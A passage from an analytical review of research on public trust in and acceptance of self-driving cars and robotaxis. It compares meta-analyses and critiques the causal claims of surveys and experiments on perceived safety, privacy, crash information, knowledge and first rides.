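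Suppose usefulness correlates at 0.61 with intention and trust at 0.52, as in Wiefel's results. Suppose also that the two correlate at 0.57 with each other, the random-effects average from Sun and colleagues' two samples. Fitted together, usefulness has a direct effect of 0.46 on intention and trust one of 0.26. The total effects, direct plus indirect, depend on the assumed direction:

| Assumption | Total effect of usefulness | Total effect of trust |
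|---|---|---|
| Trusting the car makes it seem more useful | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Finding the car useful creates trust | 0.61 | 0.26 |

With the same three correlations, trust comes out narrowly ahead under one assumption and far behind under the other. These numbers are only illustrative, and Zhang and colleagues had their own data. But Zhang's result and Wiefel's do not have to conflict, because a simple correlation and a contribution within a model are different quantities. Both results concern acceptance rather than what makes people trust the car.

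Kaye, Somoray and colleagues (2021), in *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, defined acceptance more broadly, as attitudes to the vehicles or an intention or willingness to use them. They therefore treated attitude as an outcome, whereas Wiefel had treated it as a predictor. They searched three databases, found 2,354 articles and kept 35, all on privately used vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. Usefulness, ease of use, social norms and perceived behavioural control (the belief that one is able to use the vehicle) correlated positively with both attitudes and intentions. Trust and thrill-seeking correlated positively with intentions.

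Kaye and colleagues found that people who knew more about automated vehicles were less inclined to use them. Wiefel had found the opposite, with a correlation of 0.27 across eight results and 6,959 people. This disagreement is more serious than a difference in size because the two findings would lead to opposite advice about whether informing the public makes people more willing to use the cars.

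In *Early bird catches the worm! Meta-analysis of autonomous vehicles adoption*, Gopinath and Narayanamurthy (2022) analysed a larger set of 65 studies from 58 articles, with 37,076 people. They identified six factors as critical to people's intention to use autonomous vehicles: usefulness, attitude, trust, safety, social influence and hedonic motivation (the expectation that using the vehicle will be enjoyable). Five of the six had correlations above 0.5 in Wiefel's results, and the sixth, enjoyment, had a correlation of 0.47.

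Chen, Slade and colleagues (2025) pooled the largest set of studies, 107, and interviewed 20 people for *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles*. Usefulness and trust remained significant, but ease of use and perceived behavioural control had weak effects. That makes sense because a passenger in a self-driving car has little to learn or be good at. The researchers also found that three less familiar factors mattered for adoption: perceived loss of autonomy, loss of personal control, and informational social influence, which means using other people's views and experience as evidence about the car rather than seeking their approval.

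### The factors side by side

The table compares the five meta-analyses of acceptance. Wiefel's column gives pooled correlations with intention to use and, in brackets, the number of results behind each. The other columns come from each paper's own summary of its findings, and a dash marks a factor missing from that summary. "Dropped" means Wiefel's first average was non-significant or based on too little data to use.

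| Factor | Wiefel | Zhang and colleagues | Kaye and colleagues | Gopinath and Narayanamurthy | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.68 (13) | – | An outcome | Critical | – |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.61 (28) | Second | Positive | Critical | Significant |
| Social influence | 0.58 (18) | – | Positive | Critical | Informational kind critical |
| Trust | 0.52 (14) | First | Positive | Critical | Significant |
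| Perceived safety | 0.51 (12) | – | – | Critical | – |
| Ease of use | 0.47 (17) | Fourth | Positive | – | Weak |
| Enjoyment | 0.47 (7) | – | – | Critical | – |
| Perceived risk | −0.36 (12) | Third | – | – | – |
| Knowledge of the vehicles | 0.27 (8) | – | Negative | – | – |
| Gender | 0.08 (13) | – | – | – | – |
| Age | Dropped | – | No relationship | – | – |
| Sensation seeking | Dropped | – | Positive | – | – |
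| Transparency | One study, not pooled | – | – | – | – |
| Maker's reputation | – | – | – | – | – |

Only usefulness and trust have a clear positive result in all five columns. Social influence has a clear positive result in four. Wiefel reports a pooled value for perceived safety, and Gopinath and Narayanamurthy include it among their critical antecedents. Zhang and colleagues instead modelled perceived risk, which is close to the opposite of perceived safety.

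Some of the overlap between rows isn't visible from their labels. Wiefel grouped scales by meaning, so a scale called "performance risk" counted towards usefulness and one called "(trust and) safety" towards safety. Another reviewer could reasonably have put the second scale under trust. With only 14 results for trust and 12 for safety, a few decisions like this could reverse the order of two averages that differ by 0.01.

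### How often a factor appears and how strongly it predicts

Wiefel's figures show why counting studies, as Vongvit and colleagues' ranking does, is a poor substitute for estimating the strength of a relationship. Gender ties for fifth among the 30 factors by number of results, but ties for last by the size of its correlation with intention to use. With a correlation of 0.08, it shares less than 1% of its variation with intention, compared with about 27% for trust. Gender's correlation is still statistically significant because it comes from 12,276 people. Anxiety has a much stronger correlation, −0.45, from only four results.

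Some factors recur in meta-analyses partly because they are easy to include in a study and researchers reuse the same questionnaires. Nearly every survey asks for the respondent's gender. The standard theories of technology use come with ready-made questions on usefulness, ease of use and social norms, and many teams add a few factors of their own to one of these theories.

Transparency, cybersecurity, legal liability and the chance to do other things during the journey each appeared in only one study in Wiefel's set, so their effects could not be averaged. The maker's reputation is not among Wiefel's factors. A missing factor may still be important. Support for users, for example, was also in the single-study group in 2019, and the L3Pilot project has since measured it among more than 18,000 drivers.

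Vehicle type is another gap. Most of the studies Wiefel found were about privately owned cars, and Kaye and colleagues considered only those. The self-driving vehicles the public can ride in are mostly robotaxis, and deciding to take a short ride in one is different from deciding to buy a car.

### How independent the meta-analyses are

The five acceptance meta-analyses cover 51, 36, 35, 58 and 107 articles or studies, 287 in total. The number of separate studies is much smaller because the meta-analyses share many of them. The teams searched for the same topic within a few years of each other, and the Wiefel and Kaye meta-analyses both used the Web of Science database.

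Five meta-analyses that agree on usefulness and trust are weaker evidence than five separate sets of data would be, because the meta-analyses share studies. For example, if two meta-analyses each average 50 equally large studies and have 40 in common, the chance errors in their averages correlate at 0.8. If one average is too high by chance, the other probably is too.

The meta-analyses of trust in robots, automation and AI share an author, Hancock, and all three use a similar division between the person, the machine and the setting. The 2016 and 2021 meta-analyses cover a broader range of machines, so their averages include results that are not about cars.

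Meta-analyses that share studies should agree, so where they disagree, the reviewers' choices are a likely cause. The clearest case in the acceptance group is knowledge, where the estimated effects have opposite signs. The reviewers may have included different studies, grouped questions about knowledge differently or converted coefficients differently, and each of these could contribute to the difference.

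### Why human factors came last in 2016 and first in 2022

Whether human or machine factors matter more for trust depends on how a reviewer classifies attitudes and beliefs. "I think this car is safe" describes the car, but it is also a state of the person who says it. Human factors will probably look weak if they include only traits such as personality and gender, but may look strong if they also include beliefs about the car.

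Wiefel's figures allow a rough test of whether classifying the factors differently can reverse the order. Because they concern intention to use, they can't show whether this happened in the two meta-analyses of trust. The table gives the average size of the correlations in each category, ignoring minus signs and weighting each factor by its number of results. It leaves out trust, willingness to pay and two political factors (ethics and licensing). Each row moves more factors into the human category.

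| What counts as human | Human factors | Vehicle factors |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, background, knowledge and general views of technology | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Also attitude to using the vehicle | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Also social influence, enjoyment and anxiety | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Also beliefs about usefulness, safety, risk and ease of use | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The top row resembles the result of Schaefer and colleagues, who found 0.16 for human-related factors and 0.41 for automation-related ones. Moving attitude into the human category narrows the gap but doesn't close it, even when social influence and feelings are moved too. The order reverses only when beliefs about the vehicle also count as human. So if classification explains the disagreement, the 2022 meta-analysis must have counted more than general attitudes as human factors.

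The kind of study may also have changed the order of the factors. In a typical survey, all respondents read the same description of a car, so the car's real reliability cannot explain why some trust it more than others. Those differences must come from the respondents themselves and what they believe. Surveys of people who have never ridden in a self-driving car are therefore likely to make human factors look more important, even if the car's real behaviour would strongly affect trust on the road.

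Experiments can vary how well the machine performs. In Ayoub and colleagues' simulator, students whose car missed half the hazards trusted it much less than students whose car warned them of every one. A survey about an imagined car could not have found that difference. If the 2016 meta-analysis drew more on studies in which people used a working machine, and the 2022 one drew more on surveys, their rankings of the factors could differ without any change in how trust works.

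The 2016 result is also less clear than it looks from its correlations, because automation-related factors had a large lead over human-related factors in the 16 correlational studies but almost none in the 30 studies that compared groups. The correlations were 0.41 for automation-related factors and 0.16 for human-related factors. Converted to group differences with the formula g = 2r / √(1 − r²), which assumes two groups of equal size, they become 0.90 and 0.32. The group comparisons gave 0.53 and 0.49.

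## Does believing that the car is safe create trust?

People who distrust self-driving cars often give safety as the reason. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), nearly all of 41 participants saw their lack of trust as an obstacle to using the cars, and their most common worry was whether the vehicle would drive safely and reliably. Some worried only about rare and extreme situations, while others felt uneasy about any trip on which an animal, a pedestrian or another driver might do something unexpected. *Influencing Factors of Trust in Autonomous Driving* (Xu and Guo, 2026) pooled 134 studies and found that perceived safety correlated strongly with trust, and perceived risk moderately.

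Neither kind of evidence establishes that believing the car is safe creates trust. A person who simply dislikes the idea of a driverless car may mention safety because it sounds like the most reasonable objection, and a correlation does not show whether trust or the belief in safety came first.

### How closely perceived risk and trust go together

Sun and colleagues asked 165 employees of autonomous-driving companies and 524 other Chinese drivers about both the risks and the usefulness of self-driving cars. *The Impact of Privacy Risk Perception on Initial Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same research, describes the procedure. Everyone read about a Level 3 car that could keep its lane and change lanes but needed human help in complicated situations, then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two statements covered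 perceived safety risk, meaning worry about the technology's overall safety and worry that a malfunction might cause an accident. Three covered perceived privacy risk, the worry that the car would collect too much personal information and use or share it without permission.

| | Average, professionals | Average, non-professionals | Correlation with trust, professionals | Correlation with trust, non-professionals |
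|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial trust | 3.14 | 4.04 | – | – |
| Perceived safety risk | 3.98 | 2.69 | −0.47 | −0.69 |
| Perceived privacy risk | 3.88 | 2.44 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| Perceived defects | 3.70 | 2.84 | −0.23 | −0.50 |
| Social influence | 3.34 | 4.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Perceived safety risk and trust share about 48% of their variation among the non-professionals and 22% among the professionals. The figures for perceived defects are probably too low, because the scale for perceived defects had only two statements and low reliability (Cronbach's alpha of 0.59).

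People who work in the industry saw more risk and trusted the cars less. Sun and colleagues argue that professionals know the technology better, and conclude that ordinary drivers tend to trust the cars too much. That is plausible, but they did not compare either group's trust with what any actual car can do. The two groups also differed in gender, education and driving experience, which the researchers could adjust for only statistically.

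Sun and colleagues then put all the beliefs into one regression model. Perceived safety risk was still clearly linked to trust (−0.22), and only social influence had a stronger link (0.51). Part of the drop from −0.69 to −0.22 may come from the usefulness scale, because one of its five statements, that the cars reduce accidents, is itself a belief about safety.

Privacy risk predicted trust much less well, because people who worried about their data also tended to worry about crashes. The two worries correlated at 0.71 among the non-professionals and 0.51 among the professionals. The published correlations can be used to calculate a partial correlation, which measures how much of the link between privacy risk and trust remains once safety risk is held constant. It is zero among the non-professionals and −0.16 among the professionals. Sun and colleagues' full model gives similar results, with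 a significant slope for professionals (−0.21) and a non-significant one for non-professionals (−0.06). Earlier studies they cite also disagree about privacy. One found no link with trust among Chinese drivers, and another found a negative link among adults asked about automated school buses.

A passenger alone in a driverless taxi may fear crime as well as a crash. Yin, Cherchi and colleagues, in *The roles of perceived personal safety and perceived vehicle safety*, surveyed 509 people in Newcastle in 2022 and 544 in Toronto in 2023. Each respondent made eight hypothetical choices between an automated taxi and an ordinary one, which differed in fare, waiting time, travel time and customer ratings. Respondents also rated statements about vehicle safety (such as malfunctions and pedestrians), personal safety (assault and robbery) and trust. A hybrid choice model used the statement ratings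 to estimate respondents' unobserved attitudes and, at the same time, estimated how those attitudes influenced their choices.

Vehicle safety had a larger coefficient for trust than personal safety in both cities, at 0.78 versus 0.30 in Newcastle and 0.89 versus 0.40 in Toronto. Comparing the two beliefs also requires accounting for how much each varies among respondents. The standard deviations that Yin and colleagues report seem to be logarithms, since many are negative. If so, a one-standard-deviation increase in vehicle safety is associated with an increase in trust of about 0.56 points in Newcastle and 0.57 in Toronto, compared with 0.25 and 0.37 for personal safety. Vehicle safety still has the stronger association, but its lead in Toronto is smaller than the raw coefficients suggest.

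Only one of the three trust statements was about the vehicle. The other two were about the authorities, the taxi company and the manufacturers, so the result is partly about trust in those organisations.

### Which comes first?

Three things could explain why people who think self-driving cars are safe also trust them. Believing the cars are safe may create trust. Trust may instead lower perceived risk, because people who already trust a technology tend to play down its dangers. Or people's answers about safety and trust may both reflect a general attitude to self-driving cars, without either causing the other. Any of these would produce a correlation like the −0.69 that Sun and colleagues found between perceived risk and trust.

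Researchers usually choose one of these explanations before they analyse their data. Sun and colleagues treated perceived risk as a cause of trust, and Yin and colleagues treated perceived safety as one. Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues (2025), in *The central role of trust and perceived risk*, assumed the opposite. They surveyed 938 Hungarians, half of them aged 21 or younger, about Level 5 cars. In their model, usefulness, ease of use and available support build trust, trust lowers perceived risk, and lower perceived risk raises intention to use. The coefficient from trust to perceived risk was −0.78, a large effect. But the two correlated at −0.73, so a model with perceived risk as the cause of trust would also have shown a large effect.

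Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars*, surveyed 2,000 South Koreans in 2019 and used perceived risk and trust as separate predictors of acceptance, without treating either as a cause of the other. Their summary lists perceived risk, but not trust, among the factors that mattered. That result concerns willingness to accept the cars, so it has no bearing on how trust arises.

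| Study | Assumed order | Could the data test the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, survey | Perceived risk affects trust | No, one questionnaire at one time |
| Yin and colleagues | Perceived safety affects trust, which affects choice of taxi | Partly, by comparing models |
| Kenesei and colleagues | Trust affects perceived risk, which affects intention to use | No, one questionnaire at one time |
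| Park and colleagues | None, both affect acceptance | No |

Yin and colleagues did the most to test their assumption that safety beliefs create trust. When they reversed the order, so that trust influenced the safety beliefs, the link between trust and personal safety was no longer significant. They report no such loss for vehicle safety, the belief that matters more, so the comparison does not show whether that belief leads to trust or follows from it. Neither safety belief had a significant direct effect on the choice of taxi once the model included trust. People who thought the taxis were safe chose them more often only to the extent that they also trusted them.

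The Hungarian correlations fit this order better than the one Kenesei and colleagues assumed. If trust affected intention only by lowering perceived risk, trust and intention should be only weakly related among people who see the same risk. But the partial correlation between trust and intention is 0.69 with risk held constant, while the one between risk and intention is only −0.11 with trust held constant. Some of the 0.69 comes from usefulness, which correlates above 0.8 with both trust and intention. These figures concern acceptance and don't show whether perceived safety creates trust.

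There is also good evidence that the scales overlap. One of the Hungarian trust statements was that driverless cars "can provide a robust and safe mode of transport", and one of the risk statements was a worry that malfunctions might cause accidents. Anyone who agreed with one could hardly agree with the other. Sun and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions behind many answers. Only two dimensions passed the usual cut-off, although the questionnaire had six scales, and the first accounted for 45.8% of the variation. They took this figure, which is below the conventional limit of 50%, as a sign that common-method bias was not serious. One would also expect such a result if respondents mostly expressed a single favourable or unfavourable attitude.

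Yin and colleagues' model gives an even clearer sign of overlap between trust and safety beliefs. If their standard deviations are logarithms, the two safety beliefs account for about 97% of the variation in trust that respondents' backgrounds do not explain in the Newcastle sample, and practically all of it in the Toronto sample. More would be left unexplained if the trust scale measured something distinct from those beliefs.

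### News of a data leak

To find out whether a belief causes trust, researchers have to change the belief and see whether trust changes too. Sun and colleagues did this with beliefs about privacy. In their second study, 90 professionals and 93 non-professionals read about two companies that make self-driving cars. Company Z encrypted its data and removed identifying details from personal information. Hackers had stolen the names, phone numbers, journeys and family information of company H's drivers. Every participant rated both companies' cars. The third study repeated this with 155 non-professionals, who had also rated self-driving cars in general a day earlier.

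| Group | Privacy risk, company Z | Privacy risk, company H | Trust, company Z | Trust, company H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, second study | 4.14 | 4.41 | 3.07 | 2.87 |
| Non-professionals, second study | 2.00 | 4.31 | 4.31 | 1.99 |
| Non-professionals, third study | 1.83 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 1.90 |

Among ordinary drivers, the leak cut trust by more than half the length of the scale, or about three standard deviations. The professionals' trust barely changed. They rated the privacy risk at 4.14 out of 5 even for the careful company, so the leak could not raise that rating much further.

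This is strong evidence that bad news about a company can lower trust in its cars, but weaker evidence that privacy was the reason. Everyone read about both companies, so participants could easily guess what the researchers expected. A company that lets hackers into its app may also seem careless about physical safety, such as the car's brakes. Sun and colleagues did not ask about perceived safety risk in these experiments, so they could not check whether the leak made the car seem more likely to crash.

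The results also reversed the pattern in the survey, where privacy worries predicted trust only among professionals. In the second study, the slope was much steeper for non-professionals (−0.92) than for professionals (−0.18). Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary drivers overlook privacy until someone reminds them of it. Another likely reason is that the survey model held safety worries constant and the experimental model did not.

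In the third study, reading reassuring information about company Z lowered perceived privacy risk from 2.05 to 1.83, but trust rose only from 4.33 to 4.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (According to the paper's abstract, perceived risk rose in this condition, which contradicts the paper's results.) Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary drivers respond to high risk but are insensitive to low risk. But trust was already so close to the top of the scale that it had little room to rise.

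### Crash figures and safety facts

Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how crash news affects trust. Park and colleagues note that public fear of self-driving cars has risen and fallen with the number of reported accidents, but other things also changed in those years. Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles*, asked 1,054 American adults whether they had heard of accidents involving the cars. People who have heard of accidents may follow technology news more closely or already be suspicious of the cars, so a difference in trust between them and people who haven't would not show that the news caused it.

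Two experiments avoided this problem by randomly assigning what participants read. Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles*, divided 105 American adults into two groups. One group read that self-driving vehicles have 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for vehicles with human drivers, but that the injuries are less serious. The other read that human error causes 94% of serious crashes and that self-driving vehicles could remove it. Initial trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and the gap calculated from the published test statistic was only about 0.15 standard deviations.

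Then people who had read the crash figures watched a video of a self-driving vehicle failing to detect an overturned lorry and crashing into it, while the others watched eight clips of vehicles avoiding danger. This time, trust differed between the groups by almost 0.9 standard deviations. No group watched a neutral video, so we can't tell whether the crash lowered trust or the narrow escapes raised it.

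Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, used nearly the same texts but paired each with a matching video and added a third group that received no information. The three groups, made up of 70 participants recruited through a university, did not differ in dispositional trust beforehand. Afterwards, group membership accounted for 43% of the variation in learned trust. Participants who saw the crash figures trusted the cars less than the uninformed group, and those who saw the safety facts trusted them more. The added videos may explain why the information affected trust in 2025 but not in 2022, though the participants and the trust scale also differed.

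Good news raised trust in this study, unlike in Sun and colleagues' third study, and the statistical evidence was stronger for its effect than for the effect of the crash figures. When people have moderate trust, it can rise or fall.

Neither text summarized the safety record well. The crash rate was out of date, since Park and colleagues give the American figure as 9.1 accidents per million miles for 2016 and 4.6 for 2018. The safety facts included no crash rate for self-driving cars, only figures for human drivers and an argument about what the cars could prevent. The experiments therefore show how people respond to claims about safety, whether or not the claims are accurate. A company could raise initial trust with such claims without making its cars safer.

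### Watching the car make mistakes

After reading the information, participants in Avetisyan and colleagues' study watched two recorded drives in random order. In one, the car drove smoothly and obeyed traffic laws. In the other, it could not get through a construction zone, received wrong instructions from the company's remote staff and did not clearly explain why it had stopped driving itself. After each drive, participants rated their situational trust and perceived risk from 1 to 7.

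| Information beforehand | Trust, faultless drive | Trust, drive with errors | Perceived risk, faultless drive | Perceived risk, drive with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.18 | 3.39 | 3.86 | 5.40 |
| Crash figures | 5.12 | 3.22 | 3.94 | 5.22 |
| Safety facts | 5.35 | 3.49 | 3.66 | 4.99 |

Errors lowered trust by about 1.8 points in all three groups. Averaged over the two drives, trust was 0.25 points higher in the group that saw the safety facts than in the group that saw the crash figures, and the difference was not significant. Avetisyan and colleagues conclude that the car's behaviour matters more than what people believed beforehand.

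The size of the two gaps supports that conclusion, but the experiment does not show that information stops mattering altogether. With about 23 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. Their statistical model also held learned trust constant, even though the information had changed it, so any influence through learned trust would not have shown up as an effect of the information.

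The experiment shows that a car's mistakes cause people to trust it less and to see it as riskier. It does not show that the change in perceived risk caused the change in trust, because participants rated both at the same time. The trust scale also included an item on risk, so part of any correlation between the two ratings comes from this overlap.

Avetisyan and colleagues tested whether errors affect trust through emotions. Participants rated 19 emotions after each drive, and the researchers grouped them into hostility, confidence, anxiety and loneliness. A drop in confidence accounted for about 47% of the effect of errors on trust, a rise in anxiety for 18% and a rise in hostility for 11%. These shares can't be added together because each comes from a separate model. The confidence group included the words "confident" and "secure", which are close to trust and perceived safety, so its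 large share may again reflect overlap between scales.

The experiment also combined three kinds of error. Getting stuck at a construction site is mainly a failure of competence, wrong advice from remote staff is a human failure, and an unexplained stop is a failure of communication. The results therefore can't show whether danger or unreliability reduced trust.

In a 2022 simulator study by Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues that varied a car's hazard warnings, missed hazards cut the students' trust sharply, while false alarms barely lowered it. If unreliability alone reduced trust, false alarms should have lowered it more. Missed hazards can cause a crash, while false alarms are usually only annoying, so this suggests that trust depends on whether the car seems safe. However, the instructions the students received beforehand may explain part of the difference.

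## Do knowledge and experience of automated vehicles raise trust?

Kaye and colleagues pooled studies of privately owned automated vehicles and found that people who knew more about the vehicles were less willing to use them. Wiefel's meta-analysis had found the opposite. Both results concern acceptance, but studies of trust disagree in much the same way, partly because researchers use words like knowledge, awareness and familiarity for four different things: having heard of the technology, knowing what it can and cannot do, using driver assistance in one's own car, and having ridden in a vehicle that drove itself. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, someone can own a car with lane-keeping assistance for years without learning when it fails.

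### Having heard of self-driving cars

Othman (2023), in *Exploring the Correlation Between Preexisting Knowledge and Public Perception of Self-Driving Cars*, asked 2,447 Americans whether they had heard of self-driving cars and, if so, whether they knew "a bit" or "a lot" about them. Everyone rated their trust, interest and concern from 1 to 5. In all nine regions of the country, people who had heard of the cars trusted them more and worried about them less than people who had not. Among those who had heard of them, however, people who said they knew a bit had more favourable attitudes than people who said they knew a lot.

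Earlier studies typically asked only the yes-or-no question, which combines both groups. Othman suggests this may be why their results disagree. If willingness to use the cars rises and then falls as knowledge increases, the correlation can be positive or negative depending on who answers the survey. In the invented example below, willingness has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the correlation treats the three groups as equally spaced steps.

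| | Never heard of them | Know a bit | Know a lot | Correlation of knowledge and willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average willingness, 1 to 5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 | – |
| Share of a poorly informed sample | 50% | 40% | 10% | +0.43 |
| Share of a well-informed sample | 5% | 50% | 45% | −0.13 |

The groups have the same attitudes in both samples, and only their sizes differ. A survey of the general public might resemble the upper sample, and a survey of engineering students the lower one. Wiefel's average for knowledge came from eight results, and few of the 35 articles that Kaye and colleagues covered are likely to have measured knowledge. With so few results, two or three well-informed samples could determine whether the overall relationship is positive or negative.

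### Feeling informed and being informed

Most surveys ask people to rate their own knowledge. In the American survey by Ayoub and colleagues, self-rated knowledge correlated with trust at 0.41, about as strongly as eagerness to adopt new technologies did (0.42). People who like new technology may both trust it and feel they understand it, so self-rated knowledge may partly measure enthusiasm.

People may answer even a plain question about experience inaccurately. About 77% of Ayoub's respondents said they had never been in an autonomous vehicle, in a survey that dates from 2020 at the latest. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that only 5% of adults had ridden in one by February 2026, after robotaxis had spread to several cities. Many of the other 23% of Ayoub's respondents probably counted a car with driver assistance, or answered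 carelessly in a survey that paid them 20 cents.

Two other studies link knowledge to trust, but neither shows that knowledge raises it. Staab and Liebherr showed 435 people a four-minute explainer video and concluded that feeling informed improves people's view of the cars and, indirectly, their trust. Everyone watched the video, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* reports that Robinson-Tay and Peng's survey of 323 American adults found no significant link between knowledge and perceived risk except through trust. That result is about perceived risk and comes from a single questionnaire.

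In *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) tested what people knew about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance. Their sample was 102 American and Canadian drivers whose cars had at least one of the systems and 262 drivers who had never used either. Participants judged 51 items about cruise control and 38 about lane keeping, drawn from owner's manuals and earlier questionnaires, and said how confident they were in each answer.

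The researchers separated two things that a simple test score combines. Sensitivity is the ability to tell what the system can do from what it can't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bias is the tendency to say the system can do something whether or not it can, and a negative value means leaning towards saying it can.

| | Non-owners | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cruise control | 0.59 | 0.62 |
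| Sensitivity, lane keeping | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Bias, cruise control | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Bias, lane keeping | −0.05 | −0.27 |
| Correlation of sensitivity with trust, cruise control | −0.29 | Not significant |
| Correlation of sensitivity with trust, lane keeping | −0.17 | Not significant |

Non-owners who knew more about the systems trusted them less, probably because learning the facts mostly meant learning about the systems' limits. Participants got 39 to 45% of the items wrong where a mistake meant overrating the system, and fewer than 25% wrong where a mistake meant underrating it.

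In the same group of non-owners, trust in driver assistance was higher among people who had learned about it from two or more sources, such as friends, websites or a manual, but lower among those who answered more questions about it correctly. A review that treated both measures as "knowledge" would average a positive and a negative relationship. Because both results come from one sample, they are better evidence for the measurement explanation than any comparison between separate studies, though the negative correlations are small (correct answers share 8% of their variation with trust for cruise control and 3% for lane keeping).

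The systems were also at Levels 1 and 2, which have many limits that the driver must know. Better knowledge of a robotaxi with a good crash record could just as well raise trust. What people learn probably matters more than how much they learn. DeGuzman and Donmez cite a simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler in which drivers whose training played down an automated system's limits trusted it more than drivers whose training stressed them. The more trusting drivers also looked less at the road and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the way.

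### Using driver assistance

Owners in DeGuzman and Donmez's survey trusted both systems more than non-owners did, although they understood them no better. People who already trust such systems may be more likely to buy them, but experience probably raises trust too, since the 15 novices in the on-road study of adaptive cruise control became more trusting over ten drives. The owners' bias towards saying yes suggests that drivers who use a system without incident come to think well of it without learning its limits.

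The evidence that this trust carries over to automated vehicles is weaker. Saravanos found only a small coefficient for driver-assistance experience in the L3Pilot data, and the model predicted intention to use a Level 3 car rather than trust. In a study of first robotaxi rides in Guangzhou, driver-assistance experience had no detectable effect on trust, but only 20 of the participants held a driving licence, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

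### A first ride without a driver

*An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, reports a study of 30 people aged 18 to 36 who had never been in an automated vehicle. Between October and December 2023, they rode in taxis that the Chinese company Pony.ai was already running commercially with nobody at the wheel. The 15-kilometre route through city traffic took about 40 minutes. Participants answered six questions about trust before and after the ride, on a scale from 1 to 7.

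Trust rose by 0.74 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Among the 20 licensed drivers, the rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), as one might expect with a third of the sample excluded. The ride also raised acceptance, measured as willingness to use and pay for driverless taxis, by 0.69 points, but only among men.

The six trust questions overlap with perceived safety. One was whether participants would feel safe in the car, and another was whether it offered more safety than a human driver. After a safe 40-minute ride, participants could reasonably score higher on the first question even if their view of the technology in general had barely changed. Two more questions were whether they would avoid the car in complex traffic or in terrible weather. An average over all six can't show whether the ride raised trust only for conditions like those on the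 route or also for fog and heavy rain.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, asked passengers on a 15-kilometre Pony.ai route in Guangzhou to think aloud and rate their trust every two minutes. Trust fluctuated for 16 passengers, rose for 11, stayed constant for two and fell for one. Passengers who became more trusting mostly mentioned cautious, smooth driving, such as keeping a safe distance and giving way to pedestrians, or competence in difficult traffic. Those who became less trusting mostly described unexpected driving. One complained that the car did not slow down on a hill, and another that it cut across the path of a bus.

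The two papers should not count as independent evidence, because they probably describe mostly the same rides. Each had 30 participants, 20 men and 10 women aged 18 to 36. The average ages are almost identical, and the ethics approval number is the same.

### What a control group would add

Neither paper had a control group, so anything that changed between the two questionnaires, including the car's driving, could have contributed to the rise of 0.74. Two experimenters sat in the car, which may have reassured passengers and made them want to give helpful answers. People who are anxious before something new often feel relieved when it is over. A useful control group would take the same route in an ordinary taxi, with the same experimenters and questionnaires. The difference between the two groups' gains would be a much better estimate of the effect of riding without a driver.

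Relying on volunteers is a separate problem that a control group would not solve. Someone who would refuse to enter a driverless taxi does not sign up for a study that requires it, so the results apply to young people who were willing to try one and not to people whose distrust keeps them away. Those distrustful people are the ones a company offering free first rides would most like to persuade.

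Surveys of existing customers are even more prone to this kind of selection. Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in the wild*, surveyed 811 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, where robotaxis are common. Of the 376 who had ridden in one, 82% trusted automated vehicles to be safe, compared with 43 to 45% of the 435 who had met them only as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. The national figure was 13%. The sample's overall figure of 61% is a poor estimate for the region, because the sample included almost as many riders as non-riders. If riders made up 5% of the sample, their share of American adults, the overall figure would be about 46%.

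Even if riding had no effect on trust, the gap between riders and non-riders would still appear if people who already trusted the cars had about six times the odds of taking a ride. That difference is large but not absurd for a paid service that people are free to avoid. Riding probably causes some of the gap, but a survey at one point in time cannot show how much.

Guirado and colleagues also found that only 45% of riders worried about a system malfunction, compared with 63% of pedestrians and cyclists, while about 55% of every group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. They see this as a sign that riders had learned from watching the car perform. General optimism would be a poor explanation, since it should lower both worries. But people who like machines may have feared malfunctions less before they booked a ride, so the pattern could also reflect who chose to ride.

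The same caution applies to a national survey of 8,567 adults from early 2026 by the TBD National Center, a transport research centre at the University of Texas. Respondents who had ridden in an automated vehicle were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone in one, though this result concerns comfort rather than trust.

Polls of all voters avoid the bias of surveying only people who chose to ride. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), by the San Francisco political group GrowSF, found that strong opposition to automated vehicles among the city's voters fell from 35% to 16% as robotaxis became common there. The poll measured public support rather than trust, and support may have changed for other reasons, such as news coverage or the departure of a robotaxi company with a bad record.

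### Meeting the cars on foot

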